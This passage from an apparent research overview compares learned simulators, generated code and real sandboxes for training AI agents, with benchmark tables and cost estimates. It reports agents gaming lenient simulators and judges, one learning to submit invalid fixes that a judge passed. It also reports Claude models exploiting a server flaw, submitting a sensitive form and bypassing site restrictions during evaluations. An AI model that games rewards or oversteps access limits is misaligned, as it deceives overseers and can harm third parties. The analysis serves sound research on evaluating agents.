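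| Invented state | A mistyped order number brings up an order | A search finds an address for someone who isn't in the contacts | A missing file opens and has contents |
| Lost state | An item the agent removed is back in the cart | A canceled meeting is still on the calendar | A deleted file reappears |
| Hallucinated success | The judge counts a refund when the agent has only opened the form | The judge counts a draft email as sent | The judge counts a bug as fixed though the tests never ran |

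When a simulator loses track of state, the error can help or hurt the agent. If a deleted file reappears, an agent that was supposed to delete it fails, but an agent that deleted the wrong file isn't penalized.

Some simulators invent state by design. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) produced training examples for 1,062 made-up software functions with no database behind them. When the agent first opens its shopping cart, a language model has to make up the contents and stick to them from then on. Inventing state is an error in a simulator of a real shop, where the orders already exist.

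Comparing only the form of two responses can miss a lenient transition. The real shop and the simulator might both return a field called "coupon valid", but the shop sets it to false and the simulator sets it to true. *MIRAGE* (2026), which simulates online services for software testing, therefore uses two tests. The looser one compares status codes, field names and data types. The stricter one also compares the values that the calling program reads, such as whether a user is authorized.

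### From 5 percent of attempts to most of the reward

Suppose an agent has to buy a $60 item for at most $50. It looks for a cheaper offer in 95 percent of its attempts, which works 40 percent of the time in both the simulator and the real shop. In the other 5 percent, it enters an expired coupon for 20 percent off, which the simulator always accepts and the real shop always rejects.

After each round, the developer trains the agent to imitate its successful simulated attempts. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent never gets better at finding cheaper offers. Every coupon attempt counts as a success but only 40 percent of the others do, so each round multiplies the ratio of coupon attempts to other attempts by 1/0.4, or 2.5.

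| Rounds of training | Attempts with the coupon | Success in the simulator | Success in the real shop | Share of simulated successes due to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 13% | 84% |
| 6 | 93% | 96% | 3% | 97% |

If the search for cheaper offers worked 80 percent of the time, the ratio would grow by a factor of only 1.25 per round, and the coupon would account for 17 percent of attempts after six rounds. An agent therefore comes to rely on a simulator's lenient errors fastest on tasks it finds hard.

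An uncertainty penalty can make this worse. Suppose the simulator gives the coupon a 99 percent chance of working and the legitimate search a 40 percent chance. The entropy is 0.06 nats for the coupon and 0.67 for the search. Subtracting the entropy with λ = 1 lowers the coupon's value from 0.99 to 0.93 and the search's from 0.40 to −0.27, so the gap between them roughly doubles. A penalty on disagreement between simulators would not penalize the search, but it would not penalize the coupon either if all the simulators accept it.

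Averaging more samples doesn't help either. The real success rate of the coupon is zero, so the average of n simulated outcomes has an expected squared error of

(0.99 − 0)² + (0.99 · 0.01)/n

More samples shrink the second term, which is at most 0.01, but leave the first at 0.98, because they only give a more precise estimate of what the simulator predicts.

### Correct messages and wrong records

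*EnvSimBench* tests language models as simulators under favorable conditions. Each case gives the model the full record as it stood before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's source code. The model must write the tool's response and list every change to the record.

Seven large models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the record right in 99 to 100 percent of cases where the call changed nothing. They were right in 36 to 72 percent of cases where it changed one value, and in 0 to 4 percent where it changed five. Accuracy partly recovered at seven changes, largely because some of those updates were repetitive, such as blocking a week of dates on a booking calendar. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference.

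The scores at both ends of this range need careful interpretation. A simulator that never changed anything would also score 100 percent on the cases without changes. A single wrong value fails a whole case, and about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value, such as a timestamp, that a model can't work out from the code alone. A wrong timestamp usually matters much less than a missing refund. But the models also left out whole entries. When a call should have created something new, such as a log entry for returned equipment, about three quarters of the failed predictions omitted it.

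The agent often can't see these errors. In cases with three or more changes where the record was wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right response 50 to 64 percent of the time. In the shop, the agent might read that a return has gone through even though the simulator has not recorded the refund. A judge that reads only the messages would count the task as done.

The models were not especially lenient, however. In the 20 cases where the real tool refused the call, all seven correctly left the record unchanged, although with so few cases each model's true error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Some models also refused valid calls. Four of the six examined in detail rejected a call that should have added three wildlife sightings, mostly because they treated valid latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. A language model that is given the rules and the records is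 therefore sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. Leniency may be more common when the model has to guess the rules and records, as it does in most simulated shops.

The paper's fix, constraint-driven simulation, fine-tunes a model to work from the record and the code, which are supplied at every step. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 6,230 examples got the record right in 45.3 percent of cases, versus 42.3 percent for the best large model, but it was right in only 2 percent of cases with five changes. In a system that generates new software environments, the fine-tuned model replaced a group of larger models, cut costs by over 90 percent, and raised the number of environments that passed a quality check from 191 to 204. All the models in the benchmark received the same records and code, so the benchmark measures what fine-tuning adds but not how much the explicit record helps.

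### Opponents and customers who go easy on the agent

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* measures simulator optimism over whole plans. It uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and a rules engine carries them out simultaneously. Language models served as simulators, predicting the next board from either the agent's orders alone or everyone's. A fixed policy played ten phases from each of 500 starting positions, once in the simulator and once in the engine. The policy succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start.

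The policy succeeded in 65.0 percent of games in the engine. The table shows its success rate in two of the simulators and the results of replaying its simulated orders in the engine.

| Simulator | Other players' orders | Success in the simulator | Same orders replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.7 billion parameters | Hidden | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 1.7 billion parameters | Given | 55.8% | 50.8% |
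| GPT-6 Sol, not fine-tuned | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, not fine-tuned | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When the other players' orders were hidden, both simulators overestimated the policy's results by about 18 points, even though the policy had not trained in either. The overestimate disappeared when the simulators received everyone's orders, so it came from failing to predict the opponents' orders rather than from a general tendency to predict success. The replayed plans did even worse than direct play because the policy had chosen its orders for board positions that never occurred.

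In another test with language-model simulators, the agent considered up to 32 sets of orders at a time and chose the one with the best predicted board. When the opponents' orders were hidden, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the real gain, an example of the optimizer's curse. When the opponents' orders were known, more candidates did help, and choosing among ten with the best small simulator worked nearly as well as choosing with the engine.

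An optimistic simulator can still be useful for a single round of training. A policy that imitated 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5 percent of test games. Adding 1,000 successful imagined games raised this to 53.5 percent, almost the same as the 54.0 percent achieved with 2,000 real games. The coupon also did little harm in the first round, when real success fell from 38 to 35 percent.

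Simulated customers are also too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human users and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never became really frustrated. An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing information, such as an order number.

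### Why a simulator may lean toward success

One explanation is that tutorials and manuals mostly show commands that work, so a language model trained on them may predict that a confident action will succeed. This appears to be untested. The invented refusals in *EnvSimBench* suggest that models more generally predict whatever is common in similar software, which includes refusing duplicate entries.

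There is better evidence that simulators are trained on too few failures. *EnvSimBench* tested this by training one version of its small model only on calls that changed the record. On calls that failed or changed nothing, this version predicted the record correctly 96 percent of the time but never produced the right response. It typically wrote a success message where the tool would have returned an error. Its overall accuracy on records was 47.5 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for the version trained on a balanced mix, so a developer who compared only the records would have chosen it despite its false success messages.

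Robot simulators show the same pattern. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the simulator generated a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *World Models Dream of Success* by changing the training data. After extra training on the original data, a robot simulator still rated 80 percent of failed attempts as likely successes. Adding verified failures and more successes to the data lowered this to an average of 38 percent over four training runs.

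A shortage of failures in the training data doesn't always make a simulator too lenient. The robot simulator in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, yet it generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. It may have learned about failed movements in earlier training.

A simulator may also be too lenient because its prompt reveals the goal. Lee and colleagues include the user's task in the prompt, which helps the simulator make up suitable data. If the task is to cancel order 4417, however, the prompt could lead the simulator to return a matching order, which would let the agent continue. They do tell the simulator to mix irrelevant items into its lists and to return errors for clearly impossible calls. The effect of revealing the goal also appears untested. A developer could measure it by running the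 same calls with and without the task in the prompt and comparing both sets of responses with the real software's.

### Explicit rules and a separate record

A developer can have the simulator check an action's preconditions before it writes a response. For a cancellation, it might check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has not shipped. *SynthTools* (2025) has its simulator check each call first. The simulator returns an error code if anything is wrong, and otherwise writes a response based on the recorded state. Some simulators skip this check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gecko* that StableToolBench, an earlier tool simulator, answers even invalid calls that a real server would reject.

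Simple rules work well for checking the form of a call. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, code caught every call with a missing argument or the wrong data type. Language models checked for mistakes of meaning, such as giving a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol, and caught 63 to 71 percent of them. The checks accepted every correct call. But an expired coupon can still be well formed, so rejecting it requires a rule about expiry dates and a record of that coupon's date, both of which someone has to supply.

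A simulator is less likely to lose state when the record is kept outside its own text. In *Gecko*, a language model keeps a short summary of what has changed, such as the number of apples in the cart. An agent that planned its tool calls in this simulator before making them for real completed 72.0 percent of one set of tasks. It completed 68.0 percent without the summary and 70.5 percent without the checks on tool calls.

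Lee and colleagues instead give the simulator the earlier calls and responses from the same application. Another language model rated 96.0 percent of the simulated responses as valid. But it rated only 88.7 percent as valid among responses that depended on an earlier change, such as the contents of a cart after the agent had removed an item. If these errors are independent, the simulator has a 55 percent chance of getting every response right in a task with five such responses. Removing this history from the simulator made the trained agents worse in all 28 comparisons. The best agent's success rate on the harder test of everyday apps fell from 65.4 to 45.1 percent.

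A separate record keeps whatever the simulator writes to it, including mistakes, and *EnvSimBench* suggests that writing changes to the record is the hardest part. Ordinary code could make the changes instead, but the developer would then have to rebuild part of the real software.

A simulator can also reuse real responses. In *Firefly*, 78.9 percent of the responses that reach the agent are exact copies of recorded ones. This suits tools that only look things up, but a copy can be out of date when actions change the data. Lee and colleagues describe a simulator with stored responses that returns the same result for a repeated lookup even if the agent has changed the data in between.

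### Teaching the simulator to fail

Logs can lack failures because experienced users rarely make invalid requests. *MCP-Persona* (2026) collects failures on purpose. A language model breaks valid calls by removing a required field, exceeding a limit or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers run the broken calls on the live server and train the simulator on the real error messages. This requires access to the server, and it is safe only if the server rejects the calls, since a test call that tries to cancel a shipped order could succeed.

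The kind of failure in the training data matters too. Xu and colleagues took successful robot demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for example by weakening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They compared these failures with an equal number from a robot policy's ordinary attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulator trained on altered demonstrations rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failed ones on average. The gap was only 0.014 for the simulator trained on ordinary failures. The shop's equivalent would be the same cart with a valid coupon and then with an expired one, so that only the coupon's validity differs.

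False alarms also increased. In the version that Xu and colleagues examined most closely, the simulator predicted failure for 38 percent of successful attempts, up from 31 percent. It still became better at telling successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it would rate the success higher 74 percent of the time, up from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. But low optimism alone is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. On a group of longer tasks, the simulator rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but it also predicted failure for 99 percent of the successes.

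Wrong refusals are also harder to discover because the agent stops trying the refused action, as with the shortcut in Sutton's maze. A developer therefore has to measure wrong refusals and wrong acceptances separately, using recorded calls that the trained agent did not choose.

### Confirming claimed successes

A separate judge can catch hallucinated success. Simia, described in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), uses a separately prompted language model to score each result as 0 or 1. But if the simulated shop accepted the expired coupon, the transcript shows a purchase for $48, and even a judge that reads it perfectly would mark the task as done. To catch this error, the judge needs information from outside the simulator, such as the real coupon's expiry date.

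Judges also make their own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' judge accepted 12.5 percent of failed solutions, whether the tool responses were real or simulated. It rejected 8.7 percent of successful solutions with simulated responses and 3.3 percent with real ones, so simulation made the judge stricter in this test. Accepting one failure in eight is still a serious problem on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts about 9 of those successes and 11 of the 90 failures, so more than half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

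Lee and colleagues had a judge assess each simulated attempt three times and kept those it approved at least twice. Human reviewers still disagreed with the verdict on 8 of 100 accepted attempts. Repeated voting reduces random errors. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of failure 30 percent of the time, at random, a majority of three votes accepts it 22 percent of the time, but voting doesn't help if the judge accepts that kind of failure every time.

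Real software can safely supply some of the missing information. On a customer-service benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran lookups against the actual database and simulated only the calls that change something, so the agent can't find an order that doesn't exist. However, if the agent cancels an order in simulation and looks it up again, the real database still shows the order as active. The simulator has to add its own changes to each real response, or it will lose those changes, which is the problem it was meant to prevent.

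The most reliable remedy is to repeat every claimed success in the real software and reward only those that work. In the coupon example, 43 of the first 100 attempts would need a real run. The agent would then imitate only purchases that went through, and would stop using the coupon after one round. This method saves fewer real runs as the agent improves, because an agent that claims 90 successes in 100 attempts needs 90 real runs.

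Checking a sample takes less work. About 12 percent of the first round's claimed successes are false, so 20 random checks have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false success. One is enough to alert a developer, who can then add the missing rule about expiry dates. Without that rule, the unchecked coupon purchases would still earn their reward.

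## Whether real sandboxes make learned simulators unnecessary

If a developer has a copy of the shop's software for checking claimed purchases, the agent might as well practice there from the start, since it would then have no learned simulator to exploit.

### The case for running the real program

A developer can run many copies of a program in parallel and reset each one exactly after every attempt, which nobody can do with a real kitchen where a robot is training. This removes several of the problems that learned simulators cause. Each step is the program's own output, so prediction errors don't build up and rollouts can last for the whole task. To start an attempt halfway through a task, the developer loads a saved copy of the database, which includes facts that no page shows.

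Coding agents already train in real sandboxes. Developers usually put each project in a *container*, an isolated package with a program and everything it needs to run, most often made with a tool called Docker. The agent edits the code, runs it, and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 earlier coding agents, nine of which used Docker. The best of the nine fixed 54.6 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real bug reports. *Arctic-SWE*, which also ran real code, reached 62.0 percent.

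Containers take up a lot of storage and server capacity because each task may need its own container. But *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs the real code without containers, so these storage and server requirements alone don't justify a learned simulator.

### Sandboxes written by a language model

A shop may refuse to hand over its software. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 substitute applications, in five stages:

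1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposes applications that store and change data, such as shops and booking systems.
2. It writes ten tasks for each application, assuming that the user has already logged in.
3. It designs a database in which every task is possible and fills it with sample records.
4. It writes the tools that read and change the database. An application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code on average.
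5. It writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt.

Ordinary software runs the generated database and code. If something fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. After each attempt at a task, a language model uses the transcript and the results of the database check to decide whether the agent succeeded.

These applications are still guesses about how a shop works. In their survey, Li and colleagues count such programs as world models in which the language model writes the simulator. But the guess stays fixed once it is in code. The same call on the same records normally gives the same result, and a developer who finds a wrong rule can correct it permanently.

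Wang and colleagues trained agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the applications, running 1,024 isolated copies at each training step. For comparison, they trained the same agents on the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 made up every tool response. The table gives success rates or benchmark scores averaged over the three agents. The fourth column shows results for agents trained in the generated applications with a judge that saw only the transcript.

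| Test | Before training | GPT-5 as simulator | Generated code, transcript only | Generated code, transcript and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions (BFCLv3) | 56.7 | 58.6 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 26.3 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Real tool servers (MCP-Universe) | 7.1 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |

The full method beat GPT-5's simulation for every agent on every test. But without the database check, generated code did slightly worse than the simulation on two of the three tests. Much of the advantage may therefore come from knowing whether the agent succeeded, and less from accurate responses along the way. The evidence is indirect because the experiments were not designed to separate the two, but this explanation fits the earlier finding that simulators often report a change without recording it.

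The number of training applications also mattered. Training the smallest agent on ten applications made it much worse, while training it on 100 improved it greatly and training it on 526 improved it further.

### What developers cannot copy

Some environments are impractical to rebuild in code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives search engines and real tool servers as examples and argues for simulating them with language models. *Agent-World* (2026) comes closer to reproducing such environments in code by filling its databases with information collected from the web, but a stored copy of prices or news goes out of date.

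Practicing on a paid service costs money, and a private service may not allow it. *Agent World Model* gives banking sites and hospital records as examples of systems too costly and risky for an unfinished agent to practice on thousands of times.

A sandbox can't contain real customers either, so an agent that talks to customers needs simulated ones. At this scale, a language model usually plays them. The sandbox's order records may then be perfect while its simulated customers are unrealistically patient.

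Actions on live sites can also have irreversible consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

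These cases count against practicing on live sites, but they don't settle the choice between a sandbox and a simulator. A sandbox protects real sites only if it is properly closed. In four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. When a language model only writes text about what a form would do, no form is submitted to a real site.

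Finally, some programs are slow to run. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model can process many attempts together on the same hardware, so an extra simulated result takes few additional computing resources, while the resources needed for real runs grow in proportion to their number.

### Coding agents without containers

SWE-World is the most direct attempt to replace containers with a simulator. It still uses an ordinary file system for searching, reading and editing, which are easy to run, so the simulator can't introduce errors about which files exist or what edits the agent has made. When the agent runs code, one language model predicts the output. When the agent submits its fix, another predicts the test report and whether the fix passes.

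Sun and colleagues trained both models on records from real containers. They also gave both models the correct fix for each bug, which the agent never sees. Since the projects no longer have to run, the team could add 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code repositories. The largest earlier collection in their comparison has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories.

Imitating successful simulated sessions raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2 to 52.0 percent, and reinforcement learning in the simulator brought it to 55.0 percent. In a controlled comparison, the agent scored 52.2 percent after imitating 5,700 simulated sessions and 51.4 percent after imitating the same number of container sessions. The difference is four bugs out of 500, so the two kinds of session were about equally useful for training.

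The simulator is a much less convincing substitute for running code when an agent is fixing a bug. An agent that fixed 68.4 percent of the bugs with real output fixed only 60.2 percent with the best simulator's predictions. The two results are compatible because imitation can teach an agent to search the code and test its changes even if some of the outputs are wrong, while a wrong output during a repair can ruin that repair.

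The judge is a bigger problem. The larger version's verdicts matched the real tests 77 percent of the time, and 22 percent of the fixes it passed were wrong. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate, and in a test with a small training set, reasoning raised accuracy from 58 to 71 percent. When Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a judge that didn't reason, the agent's attempts suddenly got much shorter after step 20, because it had learned to exploit the simulator's hallucinated successes by submitting quick, invalid fixes that the judge passed. Training remained stable with the reasoning judge.

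The highest reported score, 68.2 percent, comes from making eight attempts at each bug and letting the judge pick one. In Sun and colleagues' description, the judge's input includes the correct fix and the tests. Neither exists yet for a new bug, so a developer shouldn't expect the same improvement in practice.

SWE-World therefore reduces the use of containers without eliminating it. The simulator's training data came from containers, and so did the final test results.

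### When simulated training beats real training

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, which introduced Simia, reports a more surprising result on OfficeBench, a test of work with documents, calendars and email. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained first on simulated sessions and then, with reinforcement learning, on single-application tasks. The reinforcement learning used either the real test software or the language model o4-mini, which simulated the software and judged success. The table shows success rates on harder tasks.

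| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The paper's explanation is that the simulator gives better feedback. When an action fails, the real software returns a short, fixed message, while o4-mini describes the problem, such as a meeting that overlaps with a lunch break. The agent can then correct the mistake and earn the reward. In the shop, the equivalent would be replacing "request failed" with "this parcel has shipped, so use the returns form".

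This is plausible, but the explanations may also transfer some of o4-mini's skill to the agent. o4-mini averages 78.6 percent on OfficeBench on its own, and the simulator's prompt includes a sample session. Yang and colleagues ruled out this kind of help in their experiments by using the agent's starting model as the simulator. The judge may also matter, because if o4-mini gives credit more readily than the real test, the agent may get useful rewards on tasks where strict grading would give every attempt zero.

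The difference could also be due to chance. Nearly all the OfficeBench percentages in the paper match whole numbers of successes out of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If the tests are that size, simulation led by about two tasks on one test and three on the other. The paper reports a single comparison with one agent.

A developer could test the explanation by training an agent on the real software and having a language model explain each error message. If that agent did as well as the one trained in simulation, better feedback would be enough without simulating the software.

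Variety may matter more than realism or feedback. Lee and colleagues trained agents on simulated sessions with many made-up applications, none of them from OfficeBench. These agents outperformed agents trained on Simia's sessions in 13 of 14 OfficeBench comparisons, even though Simia's sessions used OfficeBench's own tools. The generated applications in *Agent World Model* also became more useful as their number grew. So a language model's main contribution may be producing many different environments, whether it simulates them directly or writes them as code.

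### A break-even calculation

Let C be the cost of a real attempt, c the cost of a simulated one, and q the share of simulated attempts that the developer also runs for real. Let L be the value lost to simulator errors, spread over all the training attempts. Simulation is cheaper if

c + qC + L < C, or L < (1 − q)C − c

L depends on how much work the agent will do after training:

L = (drop in success rate × value of a success × later tasks) / (training attempts)

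More real checks raise q but should lower L, so a developer can't set the two independently.

Wang and colleagues report that using GPT-5 to judge up to 1,024 attempts cost about $1.80, or roughly 0.18 cents per attempt. We can use this price to estimate c by assuming that simulating one response costs the same, although a long web page could cost much more. The other dollar amounts below are also assumptions unless a source is named.

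A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code. Suppose it runs for 10 seconds on a processor core that rents for 5 cents an hour. Running the test costs 0.014 cents and simulating it costs 0.18 cents, so simulation costs more even if it is always right. The test would have to run for more than two minutes before simulation could save money.

The cost of setting up the container can reverse this. If setup costs $5, the developer needs about 3,000 test runs to recover it. A popular project may easily reach that number, but a repository that supplies a single training task may not. SWE-World is therefore most attractive for large collections of projects that the agent visits only a few times each.

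Suppose a shop checkout takes ten pages, so simulating it costs 1.8 cents, while refunding and restocking a real practice purchase costs $2. With 10 percent real checks, simulation is cheaper as long as L, the loss from simulator errors per training attempt, is below $1.78. Now suppose there are 10,000 training attempts, simulator errors lower the agent's real success rate by 5 percentage points, and each success is worth $1. If the agent will later handle 100,000 orders, L is $0.50 and simulation is cheaper. If it will handle a million, L is $5, so a simulator with a low price per attempt can still be the more expensive choice for an agent that will do a lot of work.

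Generating the shop as code changes the comparison again. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that generating an application costs about 57 cents, as much as simulating 32 checkouts. Their longest training runs averaged 187 attempts per application, and a strong agent needed about 8.5 steps per task. At 0.18 cents a response, simulating those steps would cost nearly $3 per application. Running the generated code costs very little, so it is the better value if its rules are good enough. The code also has its own L, because some of its rules will be wrong.

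When Yang and colleagues trained their smaller agent, using only simulated scores saved 614 GPU-hours but lowered the average result on one test by 2.3 percentile points. This trade-off is worthwhile if the developer values each point at less than 267 GPU-hours. The researchers' corrected mixture of real and simulated scores avoided the trade-off.

The case for simulation is strongest in the work by Lin and colleagues, where a real test costs at least $625 per proposal on average, so even a $1 prediction would be far cheaper. Checking 10 percent of proposals with real tests would add at least $62.50 to the average cost of each proposal, making the checks the main expense. Lin and colleagues limited that expense by running fewer than one real experiment per 100 proposals.

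### Whether pessimism still helps in a sandbox

If the sandbox is an exact copy of the shop, an uncertainty penalty is pointless, since the software computes every outcome. But even real software can behave differently in training than in use. During testing, Sun and colleagues blocked commands that show a project's later history, because that history can contain the fix. An agent that learned to look up fixes in that history would score well in the container and fail on a new bug, even though every command had returned its true output.

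Generated applications are easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 of their generated applications, and it found bugs in 74 percent, with about four per application. The bugs made 14 percent of the tasks impossible to complete. In a manual inspection, 44 percent of the bugs involved unusual inputs the code failed to handle, such as missing or out-of-range values. A shop application with this kind of bug might accept an order for minus one item and pay the customer for it.

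Only about 4 percent of training attempts ran into an error in the environment, but that figure can leave out the most exploitable bugs, because a missing rule doesn't crash the program. An order for minus one item would go through, the database would record the payment, and a check of the agent's balance might count it as a success. The pipeline's automatic corrections wouldn't fix this either, because they respond to code that fails to run.

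Ensemble disagreement could be useful here in a different form. A developer could have several language models write the same shop independently, run each successful plan in all the versions, and reward only plans that work in every one. At 57 cents each, five versions would cost less than $3. This would catch a rule missing from one version but not a rule missing from all of them, and it would reject good plans if any version was too strict. Wang and colleagues didn't test this approach.

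Pessimism about harmful actions is useful even in a sandbox that perfectly copies the live site. A reset erases every mistake, so an agent can learn to delete an order and recreate it when the customer only wanted to change the address. The agent receives full reward if the final database looks right, but on the live site the customer might lose a discount or a delivery date.

Wang and colleagues warn that their agents have had no training in access control and could make unauthorized or irreversible changes. Their tasks never require the agent to refuse. After training, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They attribute the drop to a reward that encourages tool calls and penalizes refusals.

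A sandbox makes a more precise penalty possible. Code can record every change during an attempt and subtract a fixed amount for each deletion, payment or message that the task didn't require, without estimating the simulator's error. Someone still has to decide which changes matter and how large each penalty should be, but the shop's staff can judge that from their knowledge of the business, without knowing anything about ensembles.

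### Which approach fits which environment

The best choice depends mostly on whether the developer can copy the environment, and then on how long it takes to run.

| Environment | Most suitable approach | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Code with quick tests | Real execution in a sandbox | Solutions or test answers left in the sandbox |
| Many projects that are hard to set up | Real files, simulated execution, some real tests | A judge that passes wrong fixes |
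| Shops, calendars and other business software | The company's own test copy, or generated code | Missing rules and outdated copies |
| Search engines and changing websites | Recorded pages, with a simulator to fill the gaps | Invented or outdated results |
| Paid or private services | A simulator, with a few real calls where the provider allows them | Requests that the real service would refuse |
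| Customer conversations | Simulated customers and some supervised sessions with real people | Customers who are too cooperative |
| Irreversible actions | A closed sandbox or simulator, then human approval on the live system | An agent that has never paid for a mistake |
| Long experiments | Simulated results, with real runs of the most promising attempts | Confident errors in the unchecked results |

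Many tasks need more than one of these. To cancel an order, an agent might use the shop's database, ask a courier to return the parcel, and negotiate with the customer. The developer can run a copy of the database and simulate only the courier and the customer. At the earlier example's error rate of 2 percent per simulated step, if the developer simulates every step of a 12-step task, 22 percent of attempts contain at least one error. Simulating only two steps lowers this to 4 percent and leaves the policy far fewer errors to exploit.
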